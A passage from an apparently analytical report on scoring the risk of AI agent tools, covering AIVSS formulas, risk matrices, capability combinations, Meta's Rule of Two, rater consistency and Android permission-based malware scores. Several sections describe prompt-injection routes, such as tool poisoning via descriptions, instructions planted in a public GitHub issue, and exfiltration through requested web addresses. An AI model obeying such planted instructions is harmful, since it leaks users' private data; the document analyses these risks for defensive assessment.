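| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 | High |

The CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, with three critical, three high, three medium and one low. The AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical and three high.

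The formula compresses scores because the uplift closes part of the gap between the CVSS rating and 10, so low ratings rise the most. With a factor sum of 7.5, it closes about 73% of the gap, so a difference of one CVSS point shrinks to 0.27 points. A flaw with a CVSS rating of 0, which has no impact, would score 7.3, or "High".

OWASP presents the large uplifts as useful information. For goal manipulation, where the uplift is 5 of the 7.1 points, it recommends restricting the agent over patching the flaw. That is sensible advice, but it comes from the uplift, while the final score makes a minor flaw look similar to a serious one. (OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so a company's everyday findings might be more spread out. Agents with long memories and broad autonomy would still have high factor sums whatever the flaw.)

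Scores on other scales cluster near the bottom. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested a capability scanner on 491 samples of tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description. The scanner found at least one capability in every sample, but the average score was 9.96 out of 100 and the highest was 49.05. It rated 92.3% of the samples low risk and the rest medium. A low score isn't necessarily a mistake, because the scanner scores access, and a poisoned description can belong to a tool with very little access. But a user who read "low risk" as "not malicious" would have been wrong about every sample rated low.

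### Numbers that only give an order

Many of these formulas are flawed because their inputs are ordinal. An ordinal scale ranks things without fixing the distances between them, as finishing positions in a race do whether the winner led by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. Sums and averages are meaningful only if the distances between values are meaningful.

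OWASP warns that AIVSS scores "are not interval data". It tells users not to average scores across findings and to treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. It still considers differences across a band boundary, such as 6.8 and 7.2, meaningful.

The warning is right, but it applies to the inputs as well. "None", "partial" and "full" are ordinal ratings, and the formula adds ten of them. It also subtracts the CVSS rating from 10, which treats CVSS points as equal steps. The value 0.5 for "partial" is a convention, and 0.3 would preserve the order just as well. With 0.3, three of the official examples change as follows:

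| Example | Partial = 0.5 | Partial = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading failures | 9.4, Critical | 9.1, Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 9.3, Critical | 9.2, Critical |
| Goal manipulation | 7.1, High | 6.9, Medium |

Cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places, which OWASP would disregard because both stay in the same band. But goal manipulation drops from high to medium, a difference OWASP tells users to act on, even though nobody has changed a judgment about the agent or the flaw. The bands therefore protect less against false precision than the warning suggests. OWASP is also working on a decision tree for prioritising agents' risks, to use alongside AIVSS. A tree can at least combine ordinal answers without adding them.

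*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) uses a simpler sum. It rates each threat to MCP from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds the five ratings. Tool shadowing, in which a malicious tool interferes with a legitimate one, gets 5 + 5 + 5 + 6 + 0 = 21, or "Medium". It gets 0 for discoverability because it is hard to discover, but that also makes it hard for defenders to find, which could just as well be a reason for concern.

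Damage is also only one of five items in the sum, so a threat with no damage and full marks for everything else would score 40, more than the paper's 38.5 for the theft and reuse of login tokens. Yet a threat that does no harm has an expected loss of zero, however likely it is.

A risk matrix uses a table instead of a sum to combine two ratings, as Traceable's rule does with likelihood and impact. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a company counts probabilities above 50% and losses above $50,000 as high, and everything else as low. A tool with a 45% chance of losing $45,000 is low on both and gets the lowest rating. One with a 60% chance of losing $10,000 is high on probability and gets a medium rating, even though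 its expected loss is $6,000 and the first tool's is $20,250.

Cox found that the errors are worst when likely harms tend to be small and severe harms tend to be rare. In that case a matrix can do worse than random choice. Tools may often fit this pattern, since agents search documents all day and rarely transfer large sums. Narrower bands would reduce the errors but require better estimates, and anyone with good estimates of probability and loss can multiply them instead of using a matrix.

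### Ordinary tools, dangerous together

Even perfect weights for single tools, in any units, would miss the danger that comes from combining capabilities. Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel, which together form the lethal trifecta, are each common in useful tools. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of GitHub's official MCP server, which had all three. An attacker could write instructions in a public issue, where users report problems. An agent that read the issue could then look up information in private repositories and publish it in a pull request, a proposed change to the code.

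The outward channel can be easy to miss. A tool that only reads web pages still sends out the address it requests, and an attacker can instruct the agent to put stolen data in that address. Willison points out that loading an image or offering the user a link can be enough.

So an agent can have all three parts of the trifecta with only two read-only tools, one for internal notes and one for web pages. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's four weights, the two tools together score 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, less than a tenth of the notes server's 20, though the notes server on its own cannot send anything out.

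Better weights could fix this for a single combination, if the scorer counted each capability only once and set the threshold so that only the full set reached it. For a list of combinations, a fix may be impossible. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines ten forbidden combinations of eight capabilities. One is reading files and sending data over the network, and another is accepting network connections and starting programs. Suppose a scorer gives each of these four capabilities a weight and flags any tool whose total reaches a threshold. Each combination must reach the threshold, so the four weights must add up to at least twice the threshold.

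The same four permissions can also be paired differently. Reading files and accepting connections is an allowed combination, and so is sending data and starting programs. Each pair's weights must therefore total less than the threshold, and all four must add up to less than twice the threshold. This contradicts the first result, so no set of weights can reproduce the list, and a scorer has to check for the forbidden combinations directly.

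The list lets through a skill that can start programs and send data, although a program it starts could probably read files too. Treating "starting programs" as just one of eight capabilities understates what a shell can do.

Wang and colleagues applied the list to 1,520 agent skills from the registry ClawHub. They inferred each skill's capabilities by searching its text and code for patterns, so they tested apparent access, not malice. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 each had a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, but in 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, the two together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone.

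Most of these hits were false alarms. Because a pair can match several combinations, there were 78,878 matches. Two language models gave opinions on a sample of 200 matches, and a human made the final decisions. After weighting by how common each combination was, an estimated 18.2% of the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The most common combination, reading files and sending data, was a real risk in only 2 of 20 cases. The search for capabilities probably caused many of the false alarms. On a sample of 50 skills, its labels agreed only slightly with those of a language model (average kappa 0.17).

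If a pair's matches tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of the pairs are risky. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a user who installed ten of the 651 at random could expect about ten flagged pairs, roughly two of them risky. The other eight or so would be false alarms, but a scanner that checked one skill at a time would miss the risky pairs.

A combination of capabilities determines what an agent can do, but whether the agent does it depends on the model and the request. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download a program and run it, varying only the installed skills. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a pair of skills that together had the matching capabilities, and in 17 of 18 with no skills. The user made the request openly, so the result is weak evidence about hidden instructions, but it is a reason not to read the share of risky pairs as a probability of harm.

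Combinations also become more likely with every server a user connects. Golan Yosef of the security firm Pynt examined more than 280 popular MCP servers, as *MCP Poses Security Risks* reports. He found that 13% took input from unsafe sources, 72% exposed a sensitive capability such as code execution or file access, and 9% did both. He then estimated how often a group of servers would have both properties, but didn't disclose his formula. For comparison, the last column below uses only his published shares and assumes that users choose servers at random:

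| Servers connected | Yosef's estimate | Calculated from the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% |

Yosef's estimates are clearly higher, so they must rest on some further assumption. Still, the calculated figure rises from 9% for one server to 75% for ten, even though no individual server becomes more dangerous.

Tools on a single server can also form a dangerous combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security analysis of 10,121 MCP servers, found that vulnerabilities often come from unsafe combinations of ordinary tools rather than from isolated coding errors. It graphs each server's tools, linking two tools if the output of one could feed or enable the other. The graph can rule out some false alarms, since two capabilities are less of a concern if no data can pass between them.

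### Caps and combinations compared

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) replaces the score with a count of three properties:

- the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

An agent may have at most two of the three properties within a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with no memory of the earlier conversation. If it needs all three, it must at least be supervised, for example through human approval. An email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without private data, or ask the user before writing to anyone new.

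Meta's rule for agents was modeled on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the Chromium rule to 2019. It allows code to combine at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chromium's developers had a record of bugs to support their choice of properties. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, all but about 5 of 130 publicly known critical bugs were evidently due to memory corruption, the kind of error that unsafe languages permit. Meta gives no comparable count for agents.

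In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule because the lethal trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's third property also includes harmful changes. He soon added an objection that untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things can together do harm even without private data. One example would be an agent that reads strangers' comments and posts replies under a company's name. Willison noted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

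The invented servers show how differently the rules behave. The fourth row is the agent with one tool for internal notes, which only employees can write, and one for web pages. R is Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula at full autonomy.

| Agent's tools | Sum | Sum with repeats discounted | Maximum | R | Properties under Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 internal readers | 20 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 1 |
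| One transfer tool | 5 | 5 | 5 | 32.0 | 2 |
| One transfer tool, nine internal readers | 9.5 | 5.875 | 5 | 33.8 | 2 |
| One notes reader, one web reader | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.6 | 3 |

Only Meta's rule singles out the agent in the fourth row. That agent's R is 3.6 because both tools just retrieve information, which suggests an impact of 1. A rater who noticed that the agent could leak the notes might choose an impact of 10, which would raise R to 30.6, in Tier 1. So R can reflect the danger, but only after a person has noticed that the two tools together make the leak possible.

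Meta's rule permits the transfer tool without supervision as long as the agent sees no untrusted content. The agent could still misread an invoice and send $50,000 to the wrong account. Meta states that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. Taking the maximum score across tools does catch the transfer tool, so a scorer could use both rules. It could flag an agent if its worst tool is irreversible or if its tools complete a dangerous combination, and give the reason in words instead of adding the two results.

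A rule of this kind also reflects restrictions that don't change a sum. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones the agent builds itself. The same limit on the web reader would make it much harder to smuggle notes out in an address and would leave the agent with two properties instead of three, but its sum would still be 1.5.

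## Where the weights come from: surveys and rater studies

Narayanan and Nagaraj score an irreversible tool as ten times as dangerous as one that reads internal data, a ratio based on their own judgement. Without data on the harm that tools cause, a designer can rely on their own judgement, as they did, ask a panel of experts, or ask the people who would be harmed. The designer's own judgement takes the least effort to obtain but is the hardest for others to check. Experts know how attacks work but may not know what users would most hate to lose.

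### Asking the people exposed

*I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One* (Felt, Egelman and Wagner, 2012) reports a survey of 3,115 smartphone users about 99 risks associated with 54 smartphone privileges. Participants rated how upset they would be if an app did each thing without permission, from 1 ("indifferent") to 5 ("very upset"). The researchers ranked the risks by the share of people who chose 5. As far as the researchers knew, no smartphone platform had based its choice of warnings on user research.

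Calls and texts that cost the user money came near the top, and vibrating the phone came near the bottom. In follow-up interviews, 41 users found the lowest-ranked risks merely annoying but said they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest. Lee, Egelman and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices*, repeated five of the questions in August 2014. Each of their 1,782 participants answered two of the five:

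| What an app does without asking | "Very upset" |
|---|---|
| Makes premium-rate calls or sends premium-rate texts | 92% |
| Un-mutes a phone call | 58% |
| Takes screenshots of other apps | 56% |
| Connects to a Bluetooth device | 20% |
| Vibrates the phone | 6% |

Android's own levels are much coarser. It sorts the permissions a user can grant into normal, dangerous and special, and apps get the normal ones automatically. The two orders agree at the extremes, since vibration is a normal permission and sending texts is a dangerous one.

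Olukoya, Mackenzie and Omoronyia (2019), in *Permission-based Risk Signals for App Behaviour Characterization in Android Apps*, made a closer comparison between users' ratings and four risk levels of their own, built partly from Android's. Of the ten permissions that users had rated worst and that Android still had, six were in the top level and four in the second. This is weaker support than it seems, because the comparison leaves out the permissions that users rated as harmless. Some permissions also share a rating. For example, reading the phone's status and making calls are both rated 97.4%, probably because both ratings come from the same alarming risk.

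These percentages would be hard to turn into weights. The ten permissions all lie between 90.6% and 97.4%, so reading contacts (95.9%) would count almost as much as making calls. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 60% of answers were the maximum rating. They counted only the "very upset" answers because they didn't want to assume equal steps between the five ratings. The result is a ranking, so a scorer can't use it to work out whether a payment is twice or ten times as bad as a leaked contact list.

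How upset people were about sharing the same data also depended on who received it. On average, 42% would be very upset if the data went only to the app's own server, compared with 75% if it went to their work contacts. A permission list usually doesn't show who will see the data a tool can read.

People may also underrate harms they don't understand. Biometric data worried participants less than photos did (46% versus 76%), and Lee and colleagues suspect that many didn't know how someone could abuse it. Shell access would be even harder to rate, because most people would need a researcher to translate it into consequences first, and it can have almost any consequence.

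*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) in effect let people set their own weights. In one part of the study, 35 people from outside the software industry chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of agent action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which gives a scorer almost no basis for ranking the actions. Private information was a partial exception, accounting for 10 of the 16 "never" rules. Spending money didn't stand out, perhaps because the money was imaginary and the largest unrequested purchase was a $25 lounge pass.

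### OWASP's expert survey

In December 2025, OWASP surveyed contributors to its AIVSS project about the relative severity of the ten risks the system covers. They ranked access control violations highest, closely followed by insecure interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. Tool misuse ranked in the upper middle, and untraceability and cascading failures ranked lowest. OWASP's account of the survey doesn't give the number of respondents.

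The main text of the same document lists the risks in a different order, with tool misuse first, cascading failures third and goal manipulation last. OWASP also attributes this order to experts. Only one of the two lists therefore supports the claim that experts consider tool misuse the worst risk.

The ten factors in the AIVSS formula kept their equal weights after the survey. OWASP treats the survey as outside validation and an aid to calibration, not a replacement for the scoring method. The answers couldn't have supplied weights directly, because contributors ranked risks, such as tool misuse, while the formula adds up properties of an agent, such as autonomy and memory.

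However, a table in the document lists the factors that most amplify each risk. For the three risks that contributors ranked highest, it lists autonomy, tools and context twice each, and doesn't list opacity or work with other agents at all. This would have been a rough reason to give tools more weight than opacity.

The average ratings of the ten risks were close together, with a maximum spread of 31% of the scale. OWASP sees this as support for "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", although the formula's ten weights are equal. Close averages may mean that the contributors thought all ten risks were about equally severe, or that they disagreed. If half a panel ranks a risk first and the other half ranks it last, its average is the same as if everyone had ranked it in the middle.

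### How consistently people use CVSS

AIVSS starts from a CVSS rating, so any disagreement among the people who assign those ratings also carries over into its scores. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 people who use CVSS at work each rate four flaws from a set of eight. They had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, but only 11 had taken the official course for version 3.1, the version used in the study, and about 30% had never read the documentation.

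Their answers to some basic questions were far apart:

| Flaw | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious download through Google Chrome | Does the attack come over the network or locally? | about 70% network, 30% local |
| Malicious file opened in Adobe Acrobat | Does the attack come over the network or locally? | about 60% local, 40% network |
| Website attack through a link that the victim clicks | Does a user have to take part? | 76% yes, 24% no |
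| Attack code stored on a website, which runs for every visitor | Does a user have to take part? | 58% yes, 42% no |
| Five different flaws | Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component's security scope? | about 60% no, 40% yes for each |

On the last question, Scope, agreement was below 0.1 for all five flaws, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One participant wrote that asking 10 people for their opinion was like tossing 10 coins.

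Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) fell in a different band. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the official answers, but those who consulted the documentation while rating did better.

Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced users had called troublesome, so raters may disagree less over an average CVSS rating. But they left out the questions about how much damage a flaw does, because the answers depend too much on the setting. Version 4 of CVSS, which AIVSS requires, replaces Scope with separate ratings for the flawed system and for other systems. That may help with the worst of these questions, but the study can't show whether it does.

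Some raters also decide on a score first and then choose answers that produce it, so the weights have little influence on their scores. One participant picked an arbitrary answer about the type of attack to get the low score that seemed right.

### Language models as raters

People can agree quite well on what a tool does if they share clear definitions. Yan had three people label 120 tools from MCP servers, using only each tool's name, description and input schema. For the type of action, such as reading, deleting or spending, their agreement was 0.88 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. Cihon and colleagues got a much lower kappa of 0.30 when they rated agents' actions from source code. However, the labels in Yan's study describe declared access, and the code might do something else.

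Ratings of danger are less consistent. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) rate 6,108 tools from 1, "safe", to 5, "critical". The raters saw only each tool's name and description and were told to judge its possible consequences without considering any particular call or setting, so they were rating inherent danger. Level 3 covers lasting changes and access to sensitive data, and level 4 covers irreversible actions and system-level permissions. None of the five definitions mentions payments.

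| | UltraTool (2,032 tools) | Seal-Tools (4,076 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| All three gave the same level | 45.7% | 84.4% |
| Ratings one level apart | 37.7% | 4.8% |
| Ratings two or more levels apart | 16.6% | 10.8% |

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the two collections to their tool descriptions, which are more standardised in Seal-Tools and often more abstract in UltraTool. The consistency of a danger rating therefore seems to depend partly on how developers describe their tools.

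Models can agree with each other and still disagree with a person. A human researcher rated 150 of the tools without seeing the final labels. Those labels came from the three systems' votes and, where the votes differed widely, a review by the researchers. The human matched 60% of the labels exactly and came within one level on 77.3%, for a weighted kappa of only 0.36. The other 34 ratings were off by at least two levels. Most of these were for tools with vague descriptions of access to personal, financial or health data, where the human tended to assume the worst. A second human might have disagreed with the first, so the kappa doesn't show whether the researcher or the labels were right.

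A single model can also label the same tool inconsistently. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label ten clear and ten difficult tools ten times each. The clear tools got the same labels every time, but five of the difficult ones got different action labels between runs. Yan planned to send labels to a person whenever the model's stated confidence was below 0.6, but only 3 of the 120 tools fell below that limit, and some tools whose labels varied were above it.

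Two other studies tested models as judges of observed behaviour. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three model judges each rated 243 samples of agent behaviour three times, at the setting that minimises randomness. They repeated their own verdicts 86.6% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the judge and the question. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use risky skills, three judges largely agreed on which agents were more dangerous, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was systematically more lenient than the main judge. It often didn't count forbidden actions that had failed, although its instructions said to count attempts. Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls in 64.5% of its completed judgments, so it often judged from the instructions and a task description without opening the files.

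A model that always rates leniently may still rank tools sensibly, and a company could lower its thresholds to compensate. But if the company then replaces the model and keeps the thresholds, tools may move to a different risk band even though their access hasn't changed.

### When equal weights are good enough

This disagreement would matter less if the exact weights had little effect on the scores. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared equal weights with weights that researchers had fitted to past cases. One example predicted graduate students' grades from information such as test scores. Predictions with equal weights had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades. Fitted weights reached 0.57 on students outside the original sample, because the weights partly reflected chance patterns in that sample. Fitted weights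 did better at distinguishing neurosis from psychosis, where there were far more cases to learn from. Their correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), the statistician Howard Wainer argued mathematically that equal weights usually lose little accuracy if all the items are on a common scale and a higher value on any item predicts a higher outcome.

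Errors in the weights also matter less when the items are positively correlated, because each item carries much of the same information as the others. Suppose one score gives three items weights of 1, 2 and 3, and another weights them equally. If the items are on a common scale and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the two scores have a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between the scores falls to 0.93 if the items are uncorrelated, and to 0.81 if each pair has a correlation of −0.3.

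Equal weights may be reasonable for several of AIVSS's factors, since an agent built for ambitious tasks is likely to have autonomy, memory and many tools together. They are less suitable for a rare, extreme capability such as payment, because a tool built only to send money may have no other notable capability to raise its score if the payment weight is too low.

The usual statistics can also make a badly chosen weight seem unimportant. Suppose that a score counts ten independent capabilities. Nine are ordinary and each occurs in half of all tools, while payment occurs in 1%. Under equal weights, a tool that can only send money scores 1, while the average tool scores about 4.5. Raising the weight of payment from 1 to 5 raises that tool's score to 5, but 99% of tools keep the same score, and the new scores have a correlation of 0.97 with the old ones.

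Putting the items on a common scale, as Dawes did, would change this. Each item would be divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, making the payment capability worth about 10 points and an ordinary capability 2. That ratio comes entirely from rarity, even though it looks sensible. A permission to switch on the flashlight would also get about 10 points if only 1% of tools had it.

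Dawes could also compare his predictions with the students' later grades, whereas a designer who scores AI tools generally has no record of which ones caused losses. (Researchers on Android malware do have labelled examples and can fit weights to them.) Without that record, the designer can't work out the best weights, and so can't tell whether equal weights do almost as well. Even with that record, a correlation treats an error on a payment tool like an error of the same size on any other tool, though a single bad transfer could do more harm than a thousand minor mishaps.

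### Counting the tools that change band

A scorer without harm data can still find out how much the disagreement over weights matters. The test takes four steps:

1. Ask several experts, separately, for a weight for each capability.
2. Choose a set of weights at random from within the range of their answers.
3. Score every tool again and note its band.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often each tool changes band.

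A small test of this kind changed the value of "partial" in AIVSS from 0.5 to 0.3, which moved one official example from high to medium.

Here is a fuller one with invented numbers. Experts give 1 to 3 points for reading files, 2 to 4 for network access, 4 to 6 for shell commands and 4 to 10 for payments. The score is the sum, and 8 or more is high. With only whole numbers, it is possible to check every combination:

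| What the server can do | Score with the middle weights | Share of combinations that rate it high |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, use the network | 5 | 0% |
| Read files, run shell commands | 7 | 33% |
| Make payments | 7 | 43% |
| Use the network, run shell commands | 8 (high) | 67% |
| Read files, use the network, run shell commands | 10 (high) | 96% |

The ratings for the first and last servers stay the same in nearly every case. The ratings for the other three change in a third or more of the combinations, so they depend heavily on whom the scorer asked.

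Choosing each weight separately assumes that an expert who is strict about files is no stricter than others about shells, but some experts are probably strict about everything. With the lowest weight for every capability, none of the five servers is rated high, and with the highest weights, four are. The test is therefore also worth running with each expert's complete set of weights.

The capability labels need the same treatment. Yan simulated rules that blocked a whole category of action, such as deletion, and rules based on the model's labels let through 14% of the tools in the blocked category. If a model overlooked the shell access of the last server in the table, the server's score would drop from 10 to 5, whereas changing only the weights, within the experts' ranges, never brings it below 7.

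The payment server's score is the least stable of the five because the experts' range for payments is the widest. More raters would give a steadier average but wouldn't settle whether a payment tool should get 4 points or 10. The scorer could instead leave payments out of the sum and have a person review every tool that can make them.

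## Tests against recorded harm: Android malware and exploited vulnerabilities

Designers of tool scores lack a record of harm to check their scores against, but researchers in two older fields have one. Android researchers have collections of known malware, so they can test whether malicious apps request different permissions from ordinary ones. Security firms record which software flaws attackers exploit, so anyone can test whether those flaws have higher CVSS ratings than the rest.

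### Rare permissions as a warning sign

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or go without the app. Almost every app set off a warning. According to Capps's lecture slides, *Android Permissions* (2012), 93% of free apps had permissions that Android classed as dangerous.

Sarma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Android permissions*, looked for unusual requests instead. They compared each app with others in its store category, using 158,062 apps from Google's store and 121 malicious ones. Capps describes two of their signals. An app triggers the first if it requests any of 26 critical permissions that few other apps in its category request. A wallpaper app that asked to send text messages would probably trigger it. An app triggers the second if it requests two critical permissions that are each fairly common but rarely occur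 together. Comparing an app with its own category worked better than comparing it with all apps. A classifier trained on examples did best, but it had learned from one particular set of apps.

Peng, Gates and colleagues (2012), in *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*, turned rarity into a score. Their models learned from 71,331 store apps collected in February 2011, and they kept 378 malware samples for testing. The simplest model assumes that apps request permissions independently of each other, each with a probability θ equal to the share of apps that request it. The score is then

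score = −ln(probability of the app's exact list of permissions)

so the less likely the list, the higher the score. Requesting a permission changes the score by ln((1 − θ) ÷ θ). In 2011, 2.33% of store apps requested permission to read text messages, which makes that permission worth 3.7 points. A permission that 20% of apps request is worth 1.4.

The researchers wanted the score to be monotonic, meaning that dropping a permission should always lower it. Developers could then improve their scores by requesting only what their apps need. A permission that 60% of apps request is worth −0.4 points, so dropping it would raise the score and break this rule. Only internet access was that common, so leaving it out of the calculation solved the problem.

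The model that Peng and colleagues recommended also adjusts for danger. It treats nine especially critical permissions as about a third as common as they are, which adds roughly 1.1 points if the permission is rare. It treats 17 others as about half as common, which adds roughly 0.7. Rarity affects the score much more than this adjustment does. A permission from the group of nine that 6% of apps request gets 3.9 points, including the added points, while a harmless one that only 0.1% of apps request gets 6.9.

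In the tests, a randomly chosen malware sample scored higher than a randomly chosen store app more than 94% of the time. The rarity signals of Sarma and colleagues did clearly worse. Kirin, an older set of nine rules about risky permissions, caught about 39% of the malware and flagged 4% of the ordinary apps. At that rate it would flag about 2,850 of the 71,331 store apps.

The extra points for critical permissions made almost no difference to these results. Peng and colleagues still preferred the model that included them, because malware developers can easily drop a rare permission they don't need but can't drop one that their attack depends on.

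The researchers' most accurate model broke the monotonicity rule, because an app could score higher for requesting fewer permissions. The model sorts apps into 80 hidden classes, and in some classes most apps request a certain permission. An app that otherwise resembles photo apps but doesn't request the camera can be unusual for its class and get a higher score. That is reasonable in a search for malware, where anything unusual may be a clue, but not in a measure of possible damage, since an app can't do more harm with fewer permissions. The researchers wanted one score to be monotonic, which suits a measure of damage, and also high for malware, which suits a measure of malice.

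### Weights learned from malware

In *RiskInDroid* (2017), Merlo and Georgiu tested permission scores on a much larger collection of 112,425 apps and 6,707 malware samples. They began with DroidRisk, an earlier rule that adds up points for the permissions an app requests. A permission's points equal the share of apps that request it, multiplied by 1 if Android classes it as normal and by 1.5 if dangerous. DroidRisk therefore gives common permissions more points than rare ones, the opposite of Peng and colleagues' approach. In this collection, internet access would add more than 0.9 points and permission to send text messages less than 0.1.

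On a scale from 0 to 100, DroidRisk gave the malware an average of 71 and the ordinary apps 53. Between 50 and 80, the two groups overlapped. Merlo and Georgiu then replaced the fixed multipliers with learned ones. They divided the share of malware that requests a permission by the share of ordinary apps that does:

| Permission | Malware | Ordinary apps | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send text messages | 50.45% | 1.83% | 27.51 |
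| Read text messages | 36.72% | 1.48% | 24.88 |
| Read the calendar | 10.97% | 1.16% | 9.44 |
| Read contacts | 24.66% | 5.73% | 4.31 |
| Record audio | 12.26% | 5.40% | 2.27 |
| Internet access | 96.66% | 94.83% | 1.02 |
| Read the call log | 0.46% | 0.91% | 0.51 |
| Use NFC (short-range radio) | 0.03% | 0.61% | 0.05 |

With these weights, the average scores moved further apart, to 86 for malware and 58 for ordinary apps, but the range where the two groups' scores overlapped also widened, to 40–95. Malware that declared few or no permissions scored low in both versions.

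The learned weights would be a poor guide to damage. Recording audio gets less than a tenth of the weight of sending text messages, and reading the call log gets half the weight of internet access. Few people would rank the invasions of privacy that way. Much of the malware of that period made money by sending texts to premium-rate numbers, so text-message permissions dominate the weights, which would have been different if malware had made money another way.

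Merlo and Georgiu concluded that such formulas are often unreliable and built RiskInDroid, which averages the results of four machine-learning classifiers. On an even mix of 6,707 apps and 6,707 malware samples, they compared several kinds of evidence:

| What the classifiers could see | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Declared permissions | 92.93% |
| Declared permissions that the code uses | 88.36% |
| Declared permissions that the code doesn't use | 91.09% |
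| Permissions the code tries to use without declaring them | 79.12% |
| All four | 94.87% |

So the declared permissions contained more information than the simple formulas captured. Some of these classifiers, unlike a sum, can account for combinations of permissions.

The permissions an app declared were a better sign of malware than the ones its code used. Malware declared an average of 10.7 permissions, compared with 5.8 for ordinary apps, but the averages for permissions used were closer, at 4.3 and 3.8. Half of the malware samples requested permission to send text messages, yet the analysis seldom found code that did so. The analysis may have missed hidden code, or the malware writers may have requested far more permissions than they needed. If careless requests caused most of the difference between malware and ordinary apps, a more careful writer could remove much of it without giving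 up the attack.

The researchers also ran every app with a RiskInDroid score above 75 through VirusTotal, which combines more than 50 antivirus programs. Of the 635 such apps from Google's store, 14.6% were flagged by more than one program and 7.1% by more than 15. Without the same figures for low-scoring apps, we can't tell how much a high score raises the chance of being flagged. Merlo and Georgiu accept that a high score doesn't necessarily mean malware, and give the example of social network apps, which are risky for users' privacy without being malicious.

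### Apps compared with their peers

A permission can be normal for one kind of app and unusual for another. Store categories are too broad to show this well, and developers choose them. *You Are (not) Who Your Peers Are* (Mallojula, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) instead compared each app with those that Google's store listed as similar, an average of about 30 per app.

For each pair, they calculated the share of the app's permissions that its peer didn't request. If a flashlight app requests 20 permissions and a peer requests only two of them, the share is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. They then turned the share into a level from 0 to 4, where anything above 0.857 is a 4. The app's score is its average level across all its peers.

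Of the 11,338 apps in the study, 92 scored above 3. One was Easy Flashlight, which scored 3.1 and requested 21 permissions, including precise location and sensitive system logs. WhatsApp requested 53 permissions but scored only 2.2, because other messaging apps also request many. MobSF, a scanner that analyses an app's code, rated WhatsApp high risk and Easy Flashlight medium risk. Both rankings are defensible, since WhatsApp could do more damage but the flashlight app's access is harder to justify.

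The peer score counts every excess permission equally. The excess permissions of 27 of the 92 apps included control of the phone's vibration, which almost nobody in the user surveys minded. An app with more functions than its peers also gets a high score. Mallojula and colleagues give the example of a health tracker that the store groups with simple step counters.

The researchers didn't compare the scores with known malware, so the study has no detection or false-alarm rate. They asked 50 people each to judge whether the permissions of 12 apps were excessive. These judgments had a correlation of 0.664 with the scores, but with only 12 apps, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.90. The researchers also read the descriptions of the 92 high-scoring apps and couldn't connect at least 30% of the requested permissions with any advertised function. This evidence supports the claim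 that the apps asked for too many permissions, but doesn't show that they did anything harmful.

### Limits of the Android tests

The 93% accuracy for declared permissions comes from an even mix of malware and ordinary apps, which is convenient for training a classifier. In an app store, harmless apps vastly outnumber malware, so most alarms could still be false. Peng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring detection and false-alarm rates, which don't depend on the mix. But they assumed that store apps were mostly benign, so any malware in the store counted as harmless.

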